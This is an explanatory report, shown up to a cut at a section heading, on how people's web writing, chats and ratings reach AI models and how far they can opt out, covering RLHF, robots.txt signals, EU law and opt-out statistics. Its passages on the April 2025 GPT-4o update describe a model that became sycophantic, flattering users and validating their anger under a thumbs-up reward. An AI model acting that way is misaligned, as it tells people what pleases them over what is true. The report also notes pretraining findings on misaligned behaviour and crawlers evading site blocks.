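# Can individuals withhold their data and preferences from the systems that shape AI values?

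## How people's data and preferences reach a model's values

A large language model is a program that produces text, built by training on a very large body of writing. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, offer such models to the public as chatbots, and hundreds of millions of people now get answers from a handful of systems. On some questions, such as whether the country should admit fewer immigrants, any answer leans somewhere, even if it leans towards not taking sides. Researchers call these leanings the model's values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's value on a topic as the average probability that its answers support, oppose or stay neutral on that topic.

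In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant, first by fine-tuning it on example answers and then, usually, by training it on judgements about which answers are better. People supply material at both stages, and many never chose to. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) contrasts the "passive and involuntary" participation of people whose writing ends up in datasets with the voluntary participation of users who send feedback on a chatbot's answers.

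The same person can supply both data and preferences. For example, a nurse might keep a blog about her work, talk to a chatbot after her shifts, and rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If she doesn't want to help shape the model, what she can withhold depends on how her data and preferences would reach it.

### Published writing

Her blog reaches models by the oldest route, the collection of public web pages for training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, puts the model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The sources include pages fetched by the company's own crawler and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists similar sources, plus printed texts that the company acquired. Disclosure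 is patchy across the industry, and researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin could find no summary for 46 models, according to the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining text affects a model's values as well as its knowledge. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters (small by current standards) on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while adding ones about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

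So text in bulk matters, but the experiment made a large change to the mix of text on a single subject, which is very different from adding or removing one blog. If the nurse has written 300,000 words, that is roughly 400,000 tokens, or at most one part in 25 million of GPT-6 Astra's training text. Share is not the same as influence, but it gives a sense of scale. She does have something to withhold here, her text, and she can use a signal on her site to ask crawlers not to collect it.

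### Conversations

The nurse's chats are a second source. OpenAI may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT, subject to their settings and opt-outs. Anthropic may train on a chat if the user has allowed it or has sent feedback on it, and it may also use its employees' sessions with internal models. The nurse can refuse to provide her chats to either company for training.

It is less obvious which values a model picks up from conversations. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. For one model, Llama-3-3B, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the shift in the first 9% of training. When the same model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a machine-written dataset, it barely moved towards neutrality (0.01) and became more supportive of immigration (0.15). Bhatia and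 colleagues think WildChat is likely neutral because its replies came from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended to avoid taking sides.

Fine-tuning of this kind trains the model to produce the reply to a user's message, not to write like the user. On that evidence, the nurse's messages would help determine which subjects the training covers, while the older chatbot's answers would supply most of the stance the model learns. Companies may also use chats in other ways that neither training summary describes.

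### Ratings, and what a reward model does with them

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are different because they express preferences directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses ratings like these. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as the leading companies' main way of aligning models with human values. Basic RLHF has three steps.

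1. The developer collects comparisons. The model writes two answers, a and b, to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The resulting records are preference data.
2. The developer fits a reward model, a second model that assigns each answer a number r. The fit assumes that

   P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.
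3. The developer tunes the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty of strength β for straying too far from the model it started as.

The formula has no term for who is judging. Suppose a user asks for the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller. Answer a gives the figure and the signs of overdose, while answer b tells the user to ask a pharmacist. The nurse and 29 other raters prefer a, and 70 prefer b. The best fit puts b ahead by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. A hundred raters who were each 70% inclined towards b would produce the same number. Conitzer and colleagues trace this to RLHF's assumption that all the choices are noisy readings of one true reward function, which means the fit treats real disagreement as error. They call the result a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation".

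The third step can shrink the minority's share further. In the idealised case where tuning reaches its optimum, it multiplies the starting odds of b over a by e^((r(b) − r(a))/β). If the untuned model wrote the two answers equally often and β is 1, the tuned model gives the nurse's answer 30% of the time, which matches the raters. If β is 0.1, the odds against her answer are nearly 4,800 to 1.

A developer cannot entirely avoid settling the disagreement among raters. A chatbot can adapt to instructions, and Conitzer and colleagues consider letting a model vary its answers to a contested question at random so that it expresses several views. But someone still has to set the proportions and decide what users get if they have given no instructions. Because a shared model has one set of defaults, raters who disagree about a default cannot all get the one they want, whichever voting rule or training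 method combines their choices.

In practice, the effect of ratings on a model's values is less certain than the mathematics suggests. Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference data did little to change the values that fine-tuning had already set, because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed much the same values. They call the changes minimal, which seems a little strong, since support for action on climate change still rose by 0.20 in one of their runs. When they built a dataset in which the two answers expressed different values, preference training could reshape the model's values.

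In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, with several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became markedly sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within three days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The ratings were only one of several possible causes, but everyone who used the updated model got the sycophantic version, including people who had never rated a response.

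The nurse can withhold her ratings by not pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. She has an extra reason to consider this with Claude, because under Anthropic's terms, rating a response can also allow the company to train on the surrounding chat.

### People whom developers hire or invite

Most of the judgements in the published research come from paid raters, whom developers have recruited through crowdwork sites such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork and contractors such as Scale AI. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real knowledge work. If some of them were nurses, they may have supplied much of what the model learned about how a nurse would answer. The nurse with the blog was not among them, so she has no data or preferences to withhold from this process.

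The best-known attempt to widen the pool of raters is the PRISM dataset, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. It contains survey answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, including census-representative samples for Britain and the United States, and thousands of prompts they wrote on value-laden subjects. The survey asked them to describe, in a few sentences of their own, how an AI model should always behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) coded those replies and found that truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents. Fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. People who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted cited sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views.

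AI developers can use public consultations to ask people directly how models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model instructed to apply the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. That figure may somewhat overstate how well the Model Spec reflects people's preferences, because the ranking model had itself learned from human preference data, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI then decided which suggested changes to the Model Spec to adopt, defer or drop.

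Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles, the constitution. Anthropic's staff wrote the first constitution, and the company acknowledged the "outsized role" that this gave developers. In an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an online deliberation in which members of the public helped draft a constitution. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. The participants were all from the United States, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale criticise.

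An invited person can decline a consultation, and then the organisers hear from whoever accepts. Most people never get an invitation to decline.

### Developers' principles and machine-written text

For Anthropic's main models, the governing text is now *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document whose listed authors include "several Claude models". Anthropic took comments on it from outside experts. Claude uses the document directly in training to write practice conversations and model answers, and to rank possible answers. Conitzer and colleagues describe the original version of the method, in which a model reads a prompt, some principles and two answers labelled A and B. The probability it gives to each label becomes training data for the reward model. The model's judgement replaces the human comparison in the first step of RLHF, and the rest of the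 procedure can stay the same.

OpenAI also revises its Model Spec internally. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company may propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves it. Public feedback is one input, so the nurse can send in a comment. A writer for Lawfare said time will tell whether outsiders will ever have real authority to amend a document like Claude's constitution.

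A document of this kind can shape every answer the nurse gets without using anything she wrote, so her privacy settings don't affect its influence. If she objects, it would be because nobody consulted her.

OpenAI generated part of GPT-6 Astra's training data with its earlier models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The nurse cannot withhold this text because it isn't hers. But if her blog helped train one of those earlier models, it could still faintly influence the new one, even if she has since closed the blog to crawlers. WildChat shows that a general trait of GPT-3.5, its neutrality, carried over to models trained on its replies, but it does not show that any single writer's influence carries over in the same way.

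### Withholding data and withholding a preference

Suppose the nurse now does everything she can to withhold her data. She blocks crawlers, turns off training on her chats and stops rating answers. A reward model may still capture her preferences, because it is built to predict choices that nobody has recorded. If other nurses rate answers about painkillers and tend to like the plain figure, the model will score that answer higher, as she would have. Conitzer and colleagues recommend doing something close to this deliberately. When a developer cannot ask everyone a system affects, they suggest choosing a sample whose feedback gives nearly the same result as asking everyone.

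The inference can also be wrong. Most of the other raters may not be nurses, or they may be nurses who disagree with her on the point she cares about. The model then misrepresents people like her, and by withholding her preferences she has removed some of the little data that could have corrected it.

The data people hand over also doesn't reliably reveal what they want, because habit, tiredness and circumstance influence their behaviour too. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, calls this the inversion problem. For example, at the end of a night shift the nurse may give a thumbs-up to whichever answer is shortest, and the developer would then get a wrong idea of her preference from her data.

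### Three tests of a refusal

"Did the refusal work?" can therefore mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

- The use test: did the developer keep her data out of training? This is a question about collection and records.
- The trace test: does the finished model carry anything that came from her data, such as a sentence from the blog that it can reproduce?
- The absence test: does the model behave differently because she is missing? In principle the developer trains the model once with her data and once without, then compares the answers, for instance by the stance probabilities that Bhatia and colleagues measure. Two training runs on identical data also differ by chance, so only a gap larger than that counts.

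The use test and the absence test can give different results. A crawler may respect her wishes while another site quotes her best-known post at length, so her own pages pass the use test but the model still carries a trace of her writing. The developer may also ignore her opt-out and train on her chats, yet the model may answer every question exactly as it would have without them. In that case, her chats fail the use test but pass the absence test.

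If she refused because she wanted privacy, a null result on the absence test is reassuring. If she hoped her refusal would make the model worse or stop it from echoing views like hers, the result means it did neither, perhaps because her share of the data would have been tiny or because similar people's data filled the gap. The result might be different if a thousand nurses withdrew together.

The tests also differ in who can run them. The developer holds the records that would settle the use test. Outsiders can question the model for traces of the data, though failing to find any proves little. A direct absence test requires retraining the model. Only the developer could do that for a system the size of GPT-6 Astra, so researchers use small models or estimates. If a developer agreed to remove the nurse's data from a finished model, a process researchers call machine unlearning, a model retrained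 without her data would also be the natural standard of comparison.

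## Keeping published writing out of training data

The nurse can protect her blog more directly than the rest of her data because she publishes it herself and can attach instructions to it. Most of those instructions go in robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website. Crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically, can read this file before they collect anything else. The format dates from 1994, and its first users were mostly thinking about search engines.

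### Writing the instructions

If the nurse runs her own site, she could publish this file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /about/

User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

The file has three groups. Each group starts by naming the crawlers it applies to and then gives the rules for them.

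- `User-agent: GPTBot` names the crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training data. OpenAI has a separate crawler for ChatGPT's search, which this line doesn't affect.
- `User-agent: CCBot` names Common Crawl's crawler. Developers who train on Common Crawl's archive may never visit the blog themselves.
- `User-agent: Google-Extended` is a label for Google's AI uses. Google has no separate crawler of that name, so blocking the label leaves the blog in Google's search results.
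- `Disallow: /` asks all three to stay away from the whole site.
- `User-agent: __usage_ai-training` names a purpose instead of a crawler. The two lines below it ask developers not to train on the site, except for pages under /about/. The longer path takes precedence over the shorter one.
- `User-agent: *` covers every crawler that the file doesn't name elsewhere, and `Allow: /` lets them fetch the pages.
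- `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` permits search and refuses training. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, introduced these Content Signals in 2025.

Kevin Kelley of Anthropic proposed the label for AI training on 30 October 2026, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support. According to Alissa Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, all four have committed to support the label by 2027, and its main attraction is that site owners would no longer have to keep up with a growing list of crawlers.

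For now the nurse still needs the named groups. *One Signal, Three Decisions* (Phillips, 2026) gives 1 February 2027 as Microsoft's starting date and "early 2027" as Google's. She also can't rely on a general ban under `User-agent: *`, because such a group never counts as the new signal (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). Google also plans to treat the signal as a block on Google-Extended, so a site that refuses training may lose grounding in Gemini (the use of its pages to support a live answer) unless the owner sets Google-Extended separately.

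Rules that name crawlers are easy to get wrong. The audit in *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found robots.txt files that named nonexistent crawlers. It also found that site owners who blocked OpenAI and Common Crawl often left out Google, Meta and Cohere.

### Signals outside robots.txt

The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) is a more formal alternative. TDM stands for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. A site owner can put the reservation in a separate file, in the headers that a server sends with each page, or in a tag inside the page. Few site owners use TDMRep. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) found that it was the main mechanism for at most 1.73% of opt-outs in five European countries. The "noai" tag, which the art-sharing site DeviantArt proposed, also goes inside a page.

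Photographs and drawings can carry their own copyright notices. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, looked for these notices in CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions from the web. They searched the captions, the text visible in the images and the copyright field in each file's metadata. From a subset, they estimated that about 122 million English-language pairs had a copyright notice in at least one of these places. Hardly any had one in two places, and a developer who checked only the captions would have found about 8% of these pairs.

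Watermarks were harder to find automatically. Lee and colleagues saw them on 106 of 955 images they checked by hand. Their best detector missed about 40% of those, and roughly half of the images it flagged had no watermark. A copyright notice or watermark is also weaker than an opt-out, since it marks a work as owned without referring to training.

Unlike all these signals, a registry doesn't depend on where the work sits or what is in the file. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) describes the Do Not Train registry, a searchable database in which the company Spawning collects creators' refusals. The nurse could in principle use a registry for a guest post on someone else's site. The drawback is that somebody has to list the works and developers have to look them up.

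### The European reservation of rights

European Union law can make a signal of this kind legally binding. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone, including a commercial AI developer, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. Under Article 4(3), this permission does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", for instance by machine-readable means. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and comply with such reservations. The nurse holds the copyright in her own posts, so she can reserve this use of them.

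Courts have not settled what form a reservation of rights must take. In Lawenda's comparison of national laws, Germany recognises only machine-readable reservations, Poland also requires metadata, and Slovakia prescribes no form. The District Court of Amsterdam ruled in 2024 that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient. This gives the nurse a reason to state a general refusal as well as name crawlers. The Budapest Court of Appeal accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection, but the case was about a search engine.

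In *Kneschke v LAION*, a German case about an image dataset, the trial court suggested that a disclaimer in ordinary language might count as machine-readable. The appeal court called the question disputed, and by October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice had not decided the case. In *Like Company v Google Ireland*, the EU's Court of Justice is considering whether training a language model involves reproduction at all, and whether Article 4 applies to it.

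The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also commits its signatories to follow machine-readable preferences, and Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European developers have signed it. The European Commission consulted on which protocols signatories should recognise, but had published no list by October 2026. American law has no equivalent reservation. Courts there have asked whether training is "fair use" of copyrighted work, and held that it was in the cases against Anthropic and Meta that Lee and colleagues discuss.

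### An unfinished standard

A common technical standard would make it easier to say which signals developers must recognise. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, has had a working group on AI preferences for nearly two years. The group is drafting a vocabulary of uses that a site owner can allow or refuse, and a way to attach those choices to web pages. Its deadline has moved from August 2025 to August 2026, according to the history on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page. A meeting summary from the group links the delay to a failed "last call", the final check for agreement, after members disagreed about what counts as search.

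*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still carried a warning in its August 2026 draft that it did not reflect consensus. The draft defines training as using material to change the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. Under that definition, a site owner's refusal of training might not cover reward models, which score text instead of writing it. When several people state conflicting preferences about the same material, the draft gives priority to the most restrictive one.

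Cooper reported that by early November the group was close to agreement on training and had mostly settled search, but was still arguing about models using web pages to answer questions. So the IETF has no standard yet. Kelley's proposal has no formal standing either, since anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, though Cooper thinks adoption by four such large companies could make it the standard in practice.

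Developers could ignore even a finished standard unless a law or contract bound them to it. The working group's charter, on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, excludes enforcement, registries and the auditing of AI training from the group's work.

### Where a signal stops working

Everything so far assumes that the nurse controls a website. If she blogs on a hosted platform, the platform usually writes robots.txt. If she comments on a colleague's blog or posts in a forum, the site's owner decides. Keller and Thomson caution that a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server, so a developer cannot tell from the file whether the author agrees.

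This problem is worse for images because websites often store them with another company. CommonPool lists the address of each image file but not the page where the image appeared. Among images from the 50 largest source domains, Lee and colleagues traced 27% to content delivery networks and 19% to website hosting services. A developer who checked the terms of service at those addresses would often find the storage company's terms instead of the photographer's.

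A second problem is that blocking crawlers from a site doesn't block them from copies of its pages elsewhere. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took FineWeb-Edu, a training dataset drawn from Common Crawl, and removed all pages from sites that barred AI crawlers in January 2025. They then looked for passages of 50 consecutive words that also appeared in the *New York Times*, one of the removed sites. The share of documents with a match fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. They inspected the remaining matches and found that many were republished articles. The nurse's robots.txt file would not cover reprints of her posts on other sites either.

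Common Crawl respects robots.txt when it visits a site, but its archive goes back to 2008, and a later refusal does not remove what it has already collected. The nurse's new robots.txt file would therefore protect next month's posts better than her old ones. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in CommonPool, which is drawn from Common Crawl's archive. In one subset, about 314,000 images came from sites that now completely bar Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, probably because the owners changed their rules after the crawl. Anyone who downloads CommonPool today fetches the images from those sites again, and the standard download doesn't identify itself as any of the crawlers the owners have blocked.

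### Whether crawlers comply

A web server normally sends a page to any program that requests it, and robots.txt cannot stop a crawler that ignores its rules. The file also gives the site owner no way to check that a crawler labeled GPTBot comes from OpenAI.

Measurements suggest that crawlers comply unevenly. A large 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which Lawenda cites, reports in its title that "Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives". *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes a dispute from August 2025, when Cloudflare reported that the AI search company Perplexity had fetched pages from sites that barred its declared crawler, using undeclared crawlers and repeatedly changing the networks they came from. Cloudflare sells protection against crawlers, so it had a commercial interest in the finding. The case is also weaker evidence about training, since Perplexity's main product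 uses web pages to answer questions.

There is some indirect evidence that Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, complies when a site blocks it. In a random sample of Slovak domains, Lawenda found that only 0.35% of the sites in Common Crawl's recent records blocked CCBot, against 2.75% of the others.

If the nurse wants more than a request, she can use a service that blocks crawlers. Chowdhury estimates that more than 20% of the web is behind one such service, Cloudflare. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. It also announced that from 15 September 2026 it would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertising on newly added domains. Blocking works only if the service recognises the crawler. The IETF is developing a way for crawlers to sign their requests, which would help services recognise those run by honest operators.

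None of this settles the use test for the nurse. Her server logs could show that GPTBot had not visited her site, but not whether OpenAI got her posts from another source, such as Common Crawl. Phillips points out that site owners cannot verify that developers have respected the new training signal.

### Who sets the opt-outs

Lawenda's study is the best evidence on how many sites refuse training and who made the decision. He took every domain Common Crawl had recorded under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German country codes between July and September 2026 and crawled them all in October, and 3,445,751 sites responded. He collected their robots.txt files and other signals, then compared the files with one another and with templates from platforms and hosting companies. As a check, a language model labelled 300 sites without seeing his results and agreed with him on 299 about whether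 there was an opt-out.

Only 45,837 sites, or 1.3%, opted out of training. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Defaults set by platforms and hosting providers accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs, 71% of the Slovak ones and 15% to 20% in the other three countries.

The Czech and Slovak figures largely reflect one company's decision. Shoptet, a platform for online shops, began adding `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` to its customers' files in August or September 2026. Without that template, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%. In Lawenda's statistical models, platforms accounted for 90% of the difference between the Czech and German rates, so the national totals alone don't show that Czechs are unusually worried about AI.

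The defaults matter so much because few owners change a setting in either direction:

| Provider | What happens if the owner does nothing | Sites carrying the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | The site refuses AI crawlers | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops) | The site refuses training | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | No opt-out | 0.32% to 2.09% |
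| Squarespace | No opt-out | 0.19% |

These figures probably understate refusal, because a site that blocks CCBot is unlikely to appear in a list built from Common Crawl. In the random sample from the Slovak registry, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the list, so the list understated the rate by about a third. It also overstated the role of platforms, whose defaults accounted for 71% of opt-outs on the list but only 30% in the sample.

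Counts can also overstate how many files are individual. Lawenda counted files unique to one site as individual, but 43% of them looked machine-generated. After he ignored trivial differences such as blank lines, individual files with an opt-out appeared on 0.23% to 0.44% of reachable sites. Sites on a ranking of popular domains opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest, which affects whose writing remains in the data.

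A site's signal may also leave out some developers. Among sites that blocked AI crawlers by name, between 20% and 42% named only one operator's crawlers.

### Whether a platform's signal is anyone's consent

Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets for its users "delegated consent", though most of the users may not know that they have delegated anything. Shoptet's customers can change the setting, but they had less than three months to notice the new line before Lawenda's crawl, so leaving it alone is weak evidence that they accepted it. Squarespace's customers also leave their setting alone. Shoptet's default opts sites out of AI training and Squarespace's does not, so the difference in signals is poor evidence that the two groups of owners hold different views on training.

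The better argument is that people often let others act for them. In the *Kneschke* appeal, the Hamburg court treated an image agency's reservation as the photographer's own because the agency was a licensee under a contract. A blogging platform could write a similar power into its terms. Whether an unexplained default is enough is an open legal question.

A missing reservation may not reflect an author's choice any more than Shoptet's default reflects the shopkeeper's. European law treats a page without a reservation as available for mining, even if its author has never heard of robots.txt. The nurse, whose hosted blog carries no signal, may never have decided to permit mining.

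Wrongly leaving a site out of the training data is much easier to correct than wrongly including it. An owner who wants to be included can switch the setting and wait for the next crawl, but one who objects after training has to ask for removal from a finished model. This is a reason to honour a platform's refusal when nobody has asked the author. The refusal still isn't good evidence of what authors think, so anyone counting objectors should count Shoptet's shops separately. A question at sign-up, like Cloudflare's, would at least record a decision.

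Defaults can also exclude people who would have liked to take part. A single default can remove thousands of sites from the material available in a small language, and Lawenda did not measure how this affects models.

### What honouring opt-outs costs developers

If respecting refusals made models much worse, developers would have a strong reason to resist them. Fan and colleagues measured what they call the data compliance gap, the difference in performance between two otherwise identical models, one trained on all the data and the other only on data from sites that permit crawling. Their filter applied the robots.txt rules of January 2025 even to older crawls and removed 8% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu.

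Researchers trained models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the compliant model averaged 42.8%. The compliant model's lead comes entirely from one test, Winogrande, and without it the model trained on everything is slightly ahead, at 41.4% to 41.1%. Removing another 1,158 news publishers barely changed the result, probably because other sites repeat the same facts.

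The compliant model did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims designed to mislead it. Medicine was the clearest exception in later experiments. Fan and colleagues took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the medical pages that had opted out. Including those pages raised its score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and its score on a set of health and science questions from 44.5% to 46.9%. In the shorter training run, the corresponding differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

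When given the opening of a *New York Times* article, the compliant model also reproduced slightly shorter stretches of the original than the noncompliant model did. It answered 27.5% of questions about the articles correctly, compared with 28.9% for the noncompliant model.

These are small models, and opt-outs have spread since January 2025, so the gap could be larger for a current system. But the method is practical at a much larger scale. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model with up to 70 billion parameters, report that they applied robots.txt exclusions retroactively, including to data from older crawls. A developer can therefore respect an opt-out made after the pages were archived by removing them before its next training run.

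Fan and colleagues tested the models' knowledge but not the values they expressed. Their filter slightly changed the mix of writing, reducing the shares of news and of science and technology and increasing that of personal blogs. If the nurse leaves her blog open while large publishers withdraw, writing like hers will make up slightly more of what remains.

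## Refusing training on conversations, posts and ratings

The nurse's chats are in some ways easier to withhold than her blog. She types them into one company's service, so there are no reprints or old web archives to track down, and she can usually refuse by changing a setting. Working out what the setting covers takes longer. She also has to trust the company to respect it, because only the company's records could show whether it used her chats for training.

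### What the main chatbots do

OpenAI trains on chats from Free, Plus and Pro accounts by default, but users can turn this off and keep their chat history (*Data controls in ChatGPT*). xAI (2025) describes a similar switch for its chatbot, Grok. Google ties training to its Keep activity setting, which also controls whether chats stay in the user's history (*Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*). Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* presents training on Claude chats as something the user chooses to allow.

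Microsoft announced in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024) that it would train Copilot's models on consumer data and offer an opt-out, though it held off in the European Economic Area. It released a new Copilot app on 18 August 2026 and now says it doesn't train foundation models (the large general models behind a chatbot) on prompts, responses or files from that app. The older app still has a switch for turning training on or off.

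| Company and chatbot | Training on personal chats | Where to refuse | How long chats are kept | Can a rating override a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | On by default | Settings, Data controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes them; temporary chats up to 30 days | Yes, for the whole conversation |
| Anthropic, Claude | If the user allows it | Privacy settings | Five-year period with training, 30-day period without | Yes, for the whole conversation |
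| Google, Gemini | While Keep activity is on | Gemini Apps activity, "Keep activity" | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with the setting off | Yes, including the last 24 hours of chats |
| xAI, Grok app | On unless the user opts out | Settings, Data Controls, "Improve the model" | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Yes |
| Microsoft, new Copilot app | Not for foundation models | No switch needed | Until the user deletes them | Not for foundation models |

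Business customers generally get the opposite default. OpenAI doesn't train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces unless the organisation opts in, and xAI also excludes business content. If the nurse's hospital has a ChatGPT for Healthcare workspace, OpenAI doesn't train on the questions she asks there by default, but it may train on the same questions if she asks them outside the workspace, on her own phone.

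### What the switches leave out

Most of these switches have exceptions. ChatGPT has a separate control for voice, and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has another for the files and other context around a task. OpenAI may also train on sessions in Daybreak, its programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, even if the user has turned training off. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, whatever setting the user has chosen.

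Google's exception is broader. According to its notice, the Gemini settings don't control the processing of chats "to create anonymised data to improve Google services". A user who refuses for the sake of privacy may not mind this, if the anonymising works, but a user who wants no part in shaping Google's products can't fully opt out through these settings.

Grok has separate opt-out controls in its own app and on the social network X. X warns that Grok still learns from people who have opted out when they use features that run on Grok, such as recommendations. In some regions outside the EU and the UK, people who use the Grok app without signing in cannot opt out.

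### Ratings after an opt-out

Of the exceptions to a training opt-out, feedback is the easiest to trigger by accident. Suppose the nurse has turned off training in ChatGPT, gets a careless answer after a long conversation about a family illness, and presses thumbs-down. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may then train on "the entire conversation associated with that feedback", including everything she wrote before the bad answer. Anthropic, Google, X and xAI have similar exceptions. Anthropic stores rated conversations for up to five years, after separating them from the user's identity, and applies the same storage period to feedback from its business products.

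An opted-out user therefore can't use these buttons to tell most developers privately that an answer was bad. The exception is avoidable, since Microsoft accepts feedback on Copilot without training foundation models on it.

Ratings can improve a model for everyone. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe how OpenAI trained reward models on users' reports of false answers and other labelled comparisons, which made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. But a thumbs-up records only that somebody liked an answer, so it is a poor guide when an answer is pleasant but wrong.

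The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented example. A simplified calculation shows how a small change in the use of ratings could produce a large change in behaviour. Suppose a developer adds two rewards together:

r = r(main) + w × r(thumbs)

Here w is the weight on users' thumbs ratings, which are added to the main reward. Suppose a user asks about putting his savings into a café on an empty street. A candid answer scores 2.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 1.5 and 1.2. The candid answer is 0.5 ahead on the main reward but 1.0 behind on thumbs, so the flattering answer has the higher total once w passes 0.5. In the idealised tuning formula, with β at 0.1 and even starting odds, the odds are about 20 to 1 for the candid answer when w is 0.2 and about 20 to 1 against it when w is 0.8.

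OpenAI has not published the real weights. It said that it had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. OpenAI released the update after it did well in trials with a small group of users, and later called that decision wrong. The trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence used in training, so they were a weak check on what the training had done.

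If people who dislike flattery stop rating answers, they also remove some of the pressure against it.

The buttons also limit what people can say. Cooper and Zafiroglu analysed ChatGPT's feedback features, drawing partly on a 2023 survey with 526 responses, and concluded that they encourage quick, individual comments on performance and discourage discussion among users. A nurse can use a thumbs-down to mark an answer about painkillers as bad, but not to say that nurses should have helped decide how the chatbot answers such questions.

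### Posts on social platforms

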